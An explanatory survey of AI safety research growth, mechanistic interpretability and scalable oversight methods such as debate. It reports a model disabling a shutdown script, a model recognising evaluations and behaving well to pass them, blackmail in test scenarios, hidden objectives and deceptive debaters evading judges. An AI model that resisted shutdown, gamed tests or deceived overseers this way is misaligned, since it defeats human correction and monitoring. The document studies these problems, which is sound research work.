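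Conference papers are an especially poor measure of dangerous-capability evaluation. McAleese's table lists 100 people at three organisations that specialise in evaluations (the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research) and 122 at organisations categorised under interpretability, yet interpretability has at least twelve times as many conference papers. Evaluators presumably put more of their work into reports for governments and developers, which neither dataset covers. The staff figures are rough too, because McAleese gives each organisation a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability, and scalable oversight has no category.

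### Why papers grew faster than staff

Most AI safety papers came from people outside the staff counts, which would explain how papers could double every year if staff doubled only every two to three years.

The dataset for the three conferences records whether each safety paper's first page or acknowledgements mention any of a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model confirmed each match. In 2019, 5 of 9 papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text had one, or 16%. The number of papers with a link still doubled about every 1.4 years, but the number without one rose from 4 to 804, so outsiders account for roughly 85% of the increase.

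The 16% is a minimum, since the search missed about a tenth of the affiliations and could only find organisations on the list. Correcting for these gaps would not change the result much. The starting figure of 5 out of 9 is weak evidence on its own, but the conclusion that outsiders wrote most of the recent papers doesn't depend on it.

Most people who write these papers also don't specialise in them. *Mind the Gap!* found 20,690 authors on its safety and ethics papers, and 78% of them had only one paper in the dataset. Among those whose work matched only safety keywords, 8,401 of 9,634 (87%) had just one. That second figure is slightly inflated, because someone with several papers is more likely to have matched an ethics keyword too and been counted in the mixed group. Thousands of people contributed to a safety paper, but only hundreds had a full-time job in the field. A doctoral student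 who writes one paper on attacking chatbots and then moves on adds to the paper count but adds very little to the number of FTEs.

Even the number of papers with a link to a safety organisation grew faster than those organisations' staff, so outsiders don't account for all of the gap. Collaboration probably explains some of the rest. Google DeepMind has an author on 107 safety papers in the dataset but led only 42, so its researchers often help with work that people elsewhere lead. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, more than any other organisation. One mentor can contribute to several papers a year through such a programme.

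Safety researchers also used to publish outside these conferences. The combined number of alignment preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, when the three conferences accepted 48 safety papers. Many forum posts would never have become conference papers, but the conference count clearly leaves out much of the field's activity. Some of the later surge in conference papers could come from researchers submitting work they would once have posted online.

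Publication counts are even less useful for estimating how many people at AI companies work on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind as safety or non-safety based on their titles. It found that the safety share had risen at OpenAI and fallen at Anthropic, but readers pointed out that it missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which are on a separate website. A more basic problem is that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so a company could double its capabilities staff without any change in the papers it publishes.

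### Compared with older fields and other AI topics

AI safety's headcount has grown faster than in most of the older cases. Its doubling time is 2.3 years, compared with 6.2 years for American physics graduate students after the Second World War and six years for authors on arXiv. But arXiv consists mostly of mature fields. Research on H5N1 influenza is a fairer comparison because it was also new, and in the epidemic model the number of researchers publishing on it at first doubled every 1.9 years.

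The H5N1 figure is for authors, though, not full-time staff, and safety authors must have grown faster than safety staff. Multiplying the 0.94-year doubling time for safety papers by the older fields' papers-to-authors exponents, which ranged from 0.78 to 1.37, gives a rough doubling time of 0.7 to 1.3 years for safety authors. That is shorter than in the H5N1 model. This estimate assumes that conference papers follow the same pattern as the papers in the databases behind the older estimates, which nobody has checked.

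For papers, shares are a better comparison than counts, because machine learning has grown so much faster than science as a whole. Quantum computing papers doubled every 3.7 years from 1980 to 2021. All scientific publications double every 17.3 years, so quantum computing's share of them doubled about every five years. Its share of arXiv papers doubled closer to every ten years. The safety share of papers at the three machine-learning conferences doubled every 1.4 years. The quantum figure includes slow decades and the safety figure covers a boom, but the gap is large even after allowing for both.

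Other topics in machine learning have grown about as fast. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked topics in 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. The total number of accepted papers grew 30% a year. Papers on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, increased 16-fold, from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Safety papers at the three conferences also increased about 16-fold over those three years. Papers with "language model" among their keywords increased at least 11-fold, from fewer than 340 to 3,720.

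Khanbayov and Kurban find that AI topics commonly stay marginal for years, then surge at several conferences within one to three years. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, grew steadily. Safety's publication record since 2022 looks much more like that of diffusion models. Its growth is very fast by the standards of physics or biology, but about normal for a machine-learning topic that has suddenly become popular.

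## Mechanistic interpretability: from hand-made circuit studies to shared tools

The history of interpretability's methods is better evidence of how far it has matured than its number of conference papers, which is the highest of any safety subfield. In 2020, explaining one behaviour of one network was a whole research project, done mostly by hand. By 2025, researchers could download tools for the job and submit new methods to public leaderboards.

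### Circuits found by hand

People looked inside neural networks long before anyone called it mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back to the 1980s and earlier. It also describes work from 2014 that found that early layers of an image-recognition network detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns.

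In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues asked how a network builds complex patterns out of simple ones. In one image-recognition network they found a neuron that responds to cars. It takes input from neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and its connections favour windows in the upper part of the area it covers and wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues called a group of connected neurons like this a circuit.

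The best-known circuit in a language model dates from 2022, when Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people. In a typical example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives an apple to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) later measured the model's accuracy on it at 92%.

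Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Leaving out some complications, the circuit works like this:

1. Some heads detect that one name, John, has appeared twice.
2. Others carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. "Name mover" heads copy the remaining name, Mary, into the prediction.

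The evidence for a circuit like this comes from intervening in the network, often by activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and saves its activations, the internal values that each component produces. The researcher then alters the sentence so that Mary gives the apple and the right answer is John, and runs the model again with one component's saved activation swapped in. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give a typical score for component k, which in this example comes to

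Δ(k) = F(altered sentence, with k's activation from the original) − F(altered sentence)

where F measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". If Δ(k) is large, component k probably helps to produce the original answer.

Most of this work was specific to one behaviour. Wang and colleagues had to choose the sentences, decide how to alter them, and work out what each kind of head did. They still explained only the attention heads and left out the MLP layers, which do much of the rest of the model's processing. When they switched off the name movers, other heads that normally did little took over, an effect researchers now call self-repair. Because of this effect, switching off an important component can make it look unimportant.

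### Automating the search

In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated one step, the search for the parts that matter. Their algorithm treats the network as a graph of components connected by edges that carry information. It works backwards from the output, cutting one edge at a time, and leaves an edge out of the circuit if cutting it changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. On one task in GPT-2 small, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

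Testing edges one at a time is slow. Later methods such as attribution patching estimate the effect of every edge at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each part. A person must still choose the task and the threshold, and explain what the remaining parts do.

That last step is hard because neurons often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps as a result of superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many of them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers began applying to language models in 2023, are an attempt to recover those patterns. An SAE takes the activations at one point in the model, a list of numbers x, and learns to rewrite them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the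 basic form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first line turns x into a list of feature strengths, h. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive strength. The second line uses the active features to build x̂, an approximation of x. The SAE learns the numbers in W_E, b_E, W_D and b_D by minimising the loss. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second term adds up the feature strengths, which penalises using too many features. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

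Researchers train an SAE without specifying which features it should find. Afterwards, they or a language model look at the text that activates each feature and guess what it means. According to Barez and colleagues, by mid-2024 SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

But the sparsity penalty can distort the features. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can activate fewer features if it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead of "pig" and "mammal". This is called feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which might respond to 95% of them and miss the other 5% for no obvious reason. A researcher who inspected only the words that activated the feature would not notice the missing ones.

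An SAE shows which features are active but not how one leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for finding those links. It replaces part of the model with a more readable substitute made of sparse features, then calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph for one prompt. When one of Anthropic's models was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed a "Texas" step on the way to "Austin". Anthropic's researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even so, each attempt took far less work than the circuit in GPT-2 small, and the model was far larger.

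### Shared tools and benchmarks

In 2022 Neel Nanda released TransformerLens, a library that lets researchers read and overwrite the activations of many open models with a few lines of code. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and the text that activates them, followed in 2023. Researchers also share trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because training them on large models is expensive. In August 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models.

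Researchers build on one another's tools. In 2026 Anthropic's team introduced the J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Another project, the R-lens, improved it. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) then described a third version, which includes the R-lens improvement and can directly replace the original. Its developers released the code and the trained lenses, along with a demonstration on Neuronpedia.

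Shared tests took longer to appear. Before SAEBench, most papers judged new SAE designs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, yet reveal nothing. For SAEBench, they scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. One measure tests whether changing a few features can make a model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

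Better scores on the old measure did not reliably bring better results on the others. The Matryoshka SAE, for example, was slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. Simple baseline methods also beat SAEs on several tasks. SAE developers had therefore spent much of their effort improving a measure that poorly predicted usefulness.

MIB, released in April 2025, compares methods of different kinds on four tasks and five models. Two of the tasks, including indirect object identification, were already favourites in the field. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because hardly anyone had studied them, so researchers could not already have tuned their methods to them. For circuits, the starting point is a measure of faithfulness:

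f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, N is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit working, and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. If f is 1, the circuit reproduces the full network's preference. A very large circuit can do this without explaining much, so MIB measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. One of its two scores is the average distance from 1:

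CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

where C_k is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a fraction k of the edges. A perfect score is 0. The second score measures only how well the circuits perform the task.

The other half of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular concept. The main surprise was that SAE features did no better there than the model's ordinary neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns from examples labelled with the concept. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because SAEs are meant to find concepts that nobody has thought to label. Still, many researchers had hoped that SAE features would be better units than neurons for this kind of work too.

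Mueller and colleagues nonetheless see evidence of progress, because the benchmark showed clear differences between methods. Other researchers also began to use it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on MIB, in which entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

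Some problems with SAEs were visible before the benchmarks. In a forum comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated the effect of replacing a language model's activations at one point with an SAE's reconstruction of them. The model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

The usual score, "loss recovered", hid how bad this was. It is

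(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal prediction error, H* is its error with the SAE inserted, and H₀ is its error with the activations set to zero. Suppose these are 2.0, 2.5 and 12. The score is then 9.5/10, or 95%, which sounds excellent. But an increase in error from 2.0 to 2.5 can cancel out the benefit of most of a model's training. Bushnaq's estimate is a rough extrapolation, but Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, basically agreed and called the usual score misleadingly high.

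SAE features are also unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data with different random starting values, and in one large example only 30% of the features matched. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the result depended on the training data. Researchers found a feature for refusing requests by training an SAE on chat conversations, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

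Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025 it reported that SAEs had done worse than a linear probe on a practical task, spotting users with harmful intentions. A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable SAE features would work better on unfamiliar inputs. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), this prediction was mostly false, and SAEs did similarly badly at removing unwanted knowledge from a model. The team made SAEs a lower priority.

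*A Pragmatic Vision* announced in December 2025 that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would instead work on specific safety problems, using the simplest method that worked. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with the progress of the ambitious programme, including their own work. They also found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools, which matter most for safety.

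One example of the new approach is a study of why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they rewrote the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network.

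Nanda and colleagues still think SAEs are useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model has learned any facts about a person or place. They mainly regret judging progress by reconstruction and sparsity for so long. It is a good sign that a leading team dropped a favoured method after it did worse in a fair comparison. But the comparison came more than a year after the method became popular, when the subfield had already invested heavily in it.

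### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao defended the ambitious programme the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging software by printing a value here and there, which gives small and often misleading clues. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger. Gao also argues that future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

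Gao also disputes the claim that progress has been poor. The circuit for indirect object identification that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, so over 1,500 channels in all. OpenAI's researchers have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and their explanations pass a slightly stricter test of faithfulness. But they trained new models to have simple circuits, while Wang and colleagues had to work with an existing model. Gao expects the techniques to extend to existing models. If they don't, the comparison mostly shows that people can build a small network that they can understand.

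One reader objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large network in mind. The goal might then narrow to answering particular questions more reliably, but self-repair makes even that difficult, and this narrower goal is hard to distinguish from what the pragmatists already do. Another reader defended the ambitious programme by arguing that if developers train models until a monitor stops flagging problems, the models may learn to hide what the monitor detects. Someone who understood what caused the bad behaviour could correct the cause directly.

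The disagreement is partly about time and partly about measurement. Nanda and colleagues want work that pays off within about ten years and particularly value results within two to five, while the second reader thought the ambitious programme could succeed given ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao takes the zero scores to mean there is plenty of room to measure improvement, but a sceptic could just as easily conclude that the programme has barely started.

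### Use in audits and monitoring

Developers now use interpretability on their own models before release. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team used the difference in the model's activations between two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, a technique called steering, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

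This is a striking result for so simple a method, and SAE features did not beat it. However, Nanda and colleagues report that several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone in the test scenarios. The result therefore depends on which direction researchers choose, and any direction might change something besides the model's awareness of the test, so the 8% is not a precise estimate of how the model would behave in real use.

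Experiments with a known answer avoid some of this uncertainty. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* summarises an exercise in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and several other teams tried to discover it. SAEs were among the most effective tools, along with two methods that don't require looking inside the model, searching the training data and writing the first words of the model's answer for it.

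*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, for describing activations in plain English. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

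This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it on a benchmark for investigating deliberately misaligned models. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the describing model can invent thoughts. That is a serious weakness if a developer relies on the tool alone.

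Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that over the previous year the team moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also spends more time investigating real incidents, such as attacks by AI systems on other people's computers.

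Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

SAEs have survived all this as one tool among several. Anthropic's update for June 2026 still called them valuable and described a new version.

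### Standards of evidence

Agreement on what counts as good evidence has developed more slowly than the tools. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks perform the same mathematical task. In 2025 a third study found that each was partly right, and that the first two studies' methods had made their results impossible to compare. Results from activation patching are also easy to distort, because using a different altered sentence can change the outcome, and measuring probabilities instead of the model's raw scores can reverse the ranking of components.

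Lee and colleagues ask whether interpretability methods make claims that evidence could disprove, that other researchers can reproduce, and that predict new behaviour. They judge four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
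| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. The ratings are the authors' judgement, not experimental results. Two of the four fall outside most definitions of mechanistic interpretability: attention maps, which show which words a model attends to, and concept bottleneck models, which are networks trained to use labelled concepts. The "no" for the reproducibility of SAEs is the best supported rating, given how much their features vary with the training data and the random starting point.

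The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues describes the subfield's scope and standards as still evolving. It proposes its own five-dimension framework for evaluating claims, which suggests that researchers did not already share one. It also lists six research orientations, from pragmatic work to models that interpret themselves.

Fazl Barez is an author of all three critiques, so they are not fully independent. But the MIB team, which includes none of the critiques' authors, also wrote in 2025 that measures of circuit quality were largely unstandardised.

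Shared tools are therefore the most mature part of mechanistic interpretability. Uptake is recent, and the strongest examples come from Anthropic. Agreement on goals has, if anything, weakened, since the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from the aim that once defined the subfield.

Lan and colleagues point to biology as a model for common standards. In 2001, researchers there agreed on the minimum information that a study using microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, must report. Microarrays had then been in use for six years. Mechanistic interpretability is now about the same age, counting from Olah and colleagues' work in 2020, but it has no equivalent agreement, so it is slightly behind by this one precedent.

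## Scalable oversight: from proposals to training methods

Scalable oversight developed in almost the opposite order to mechanistic interpretability. Its main theory dates from 2018, when language models were too weak to carry out the procedures it described. Researchers have spent the years since testing whether those procedures work.

### Three proposals from 2018

The three best-known proposals all use AI to help a person judge AI, but the helper's role differs. In debate, the helper argues against another AI system. In iterated amplification, it answers parts of the question. In recursive reward modelling, it helps the person check a more capable system's work.

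Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out debate as a game:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, the best strategy for both AI systems in a debate is to tell the truth, and a model trained through debate should give honest answers even without one.

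*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer directly. At first the model's answers are useless, so it learns only what the person can do alone. With help from the slightly better model, the person can answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. On the podcast AXRP (2021), researcher Beth Barnes described the result as a tree that gains a level with each round, so the final model should imitate a huge team of people working on parts of the problem.

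Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a simple program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question rather than tens of millions of correct answers. The tests showed that the training could be stable, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the tests could not show whether people can break up messy real problems.

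Recursive reward modelling builds on the reward models used in RLHF. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a version in which a user first trains a simple assistant in the ordinary way. That assistant helps the user evaluate a more capable one, which helps with the next, and so on. To train a model to write fantasy novels, for example, the user could have assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The method depends on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues left open whether an early assistant's mistakes would grow as the chain got longer.

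### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are debating how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The judge can add and can check whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to check them all. Irving and colleagues proposed a rule that requires Alice to give a count for each half of the range and lets Bob pick a half where her count is wrong.

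| Range in dispute | Alice's claims | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 (7 primes) | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 (3 primes) | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 (2 primes) | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 (1 prime) | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice's counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Her only safe move was to say six at the start. Each step halves the range, so a dispute about the first billion numbers would take about 30 steps, and the judge would still need to test only one number.

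Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. They replace the human judge with H, a program that runs in polynomial time: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. What H can decide depends on how much help it gets:

- **H(q):** H answers the question q alone. This covers the class of problems called P.
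- **∃x H(q, x):** One AI system finds a solution x, and H checks it. This covers the class NP.
- **∃x ∀y H(q, x, y):** One system proposes x, and H accepts it only if it survives every possible objection y.
- **∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …):** The systems keep alternating. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, this covers every problem in PSPACE.

PSPACE contains all the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. With optimal debaters, a judge could therefore decide questions that it probably couldn't answer, or even check, alone.

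But the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for real AI systems. In their one experiment, debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that received no other input. With four pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

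In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. In the early trials, even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour were unreliable.

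The dishonest debaters dodged questions and reinterpreted their earlier statements. The team responded by narrowing each round to one disputed claim. It also let debaters question a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate, who would not know which answer had since become convenient. In practice, a teammate could play the copy.

One problem remained after these changes. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a flaw that neither side could find, which they call an obfuscated argument. Their simplest example is about whether RSA-2048, an enormous number used as a challenge in cryptography, has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater gives a standard proof that it does. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must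 be false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. By contrast, Bob won the debate about primes because he could always tell which half was false.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, but they could construct subtler versions for every physics question they had been studying. They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only answers the debaters could have verified with that power, which excludes most of the problems that make PSPACE impressive.

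Later theory relaxed the assumptions behind debate. The original theory covered only deterministic AI systems, and the honest debater might have to simulate one for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many, and the system can behave randomly.

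A polynomial number of steps can still be too many. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system might reach a conclusion by a short route that only another AI can follow, while the version a human could judge is too long for anyone to write out. The debaters then have to split the problem up and explore only part of it, which gives obfuscated arguments another way to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute says the dishonest strategy is computationally efficient but forces the honest side to solve a computationally harder problem.

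In 2025 Brown-Cohen and others proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, so a prover that doesn't know where the flaw in its argument is can't exploit it. The guarantee requires a new assumption that the conclusion does not depend on tiny errors in these probabilities. Debate researchers disagree about how much the result reduces the problem in practice.

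Even a perfect protocol would leave another problem, which is how to train the model. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the PSPACE result is about certifying answers, and that a developer also needs a training process that teaches a model to find them.

### Experiments with language models

By 2021 language models were good enough to test realistically whether breaking up tasks worked. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a mixture of amplification and recursive reward modelling to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the whole book. At each step, people judged the summary only against the text the model had just summarised. Judging summaries against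 the whole book would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive, because someone would have had to read the book.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which it had not seen in training. They paid two people to read each one and rate the summaries out of 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, but on average they were far worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored well below the individual steps, which suggests that mistakes build up as Leike and colleagues feared. Splitting the book created some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, the model lacked the wider scene and reported a request for the heroine's hand for a dance as a marriage proposal.

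In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a more general test called sandwiching. It uses tasks where a model knows more than its supervisors but less than experts. The supervisors try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then check how well they did.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with two sets of 100 questions, one from specialist exams and one about short stories of roughly 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to read. On the exam questions, participants scored 57% by themselves and 75% when they could chat with a model, while the model's best score by itself was 66%. On the story questions, the scores were 49%, 77% and 67%. Published estimates of expert accuracy were 90% for the exam questions and 94% for the story questions.

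The gains are large, but the study was small and its design somewhat favored the method. Only five people did each task, and the analysis left out one person from each group who had done too well without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On exam questions where the group's combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right 81% of the time.

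Weak-to-strong generalisation takes a different approach. It leaves the supervision as it is and asks whether a strong model can learn the right lesson from a teacher who makes mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human teacher. They trained a strong model on the small model's answers and measured the share of the performance gap it recovered:

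PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 standard language tasks, the PGR was typically about 0.5. It rose to nearly 0.8 when training also encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions, even where these contradicted the teacher. But results were poor on the task closest to real alignment training, which used the data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward model. Burns and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 had already read much text by people who could do these tasks, and that knowledge no human has might be harder to draw out. A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), adds that the teacher still needs to be fairly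 good, and that too much training makes the student copy the teacher's errors.

### Does debate help the judge?

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about trials with human debaters, calls consultancy a stand-in for RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares it to ordinary chatbot use, where a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer. In the human trials, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

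*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Judges who could not read the story chose between two answers. The debaters could read and quote from it, and software checked whether their quotations were real.

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 48% | 60% |
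| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping those that another model predicted the judge would prefer. Persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is some of the best evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when an opponent is present. Truth has a smaller advantage without an opponent. In the one-to-one conversations that *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes, models were equally persuasive on the true and false sides when people started out unsure. Arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders.

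Debate may have helped Khan and colleagues' judges mainly by showing them quotations from a story they couldn't read. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal review this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and note that the benefit of debate shrinks when judges can read the passage.

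*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Elasky and colleagues describe the gains as weak or absent when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The comparison also overstates debate's advantage, because a consultant that must defend a wrong answer half the time is less helpful than a model that can choose which answer to defend.

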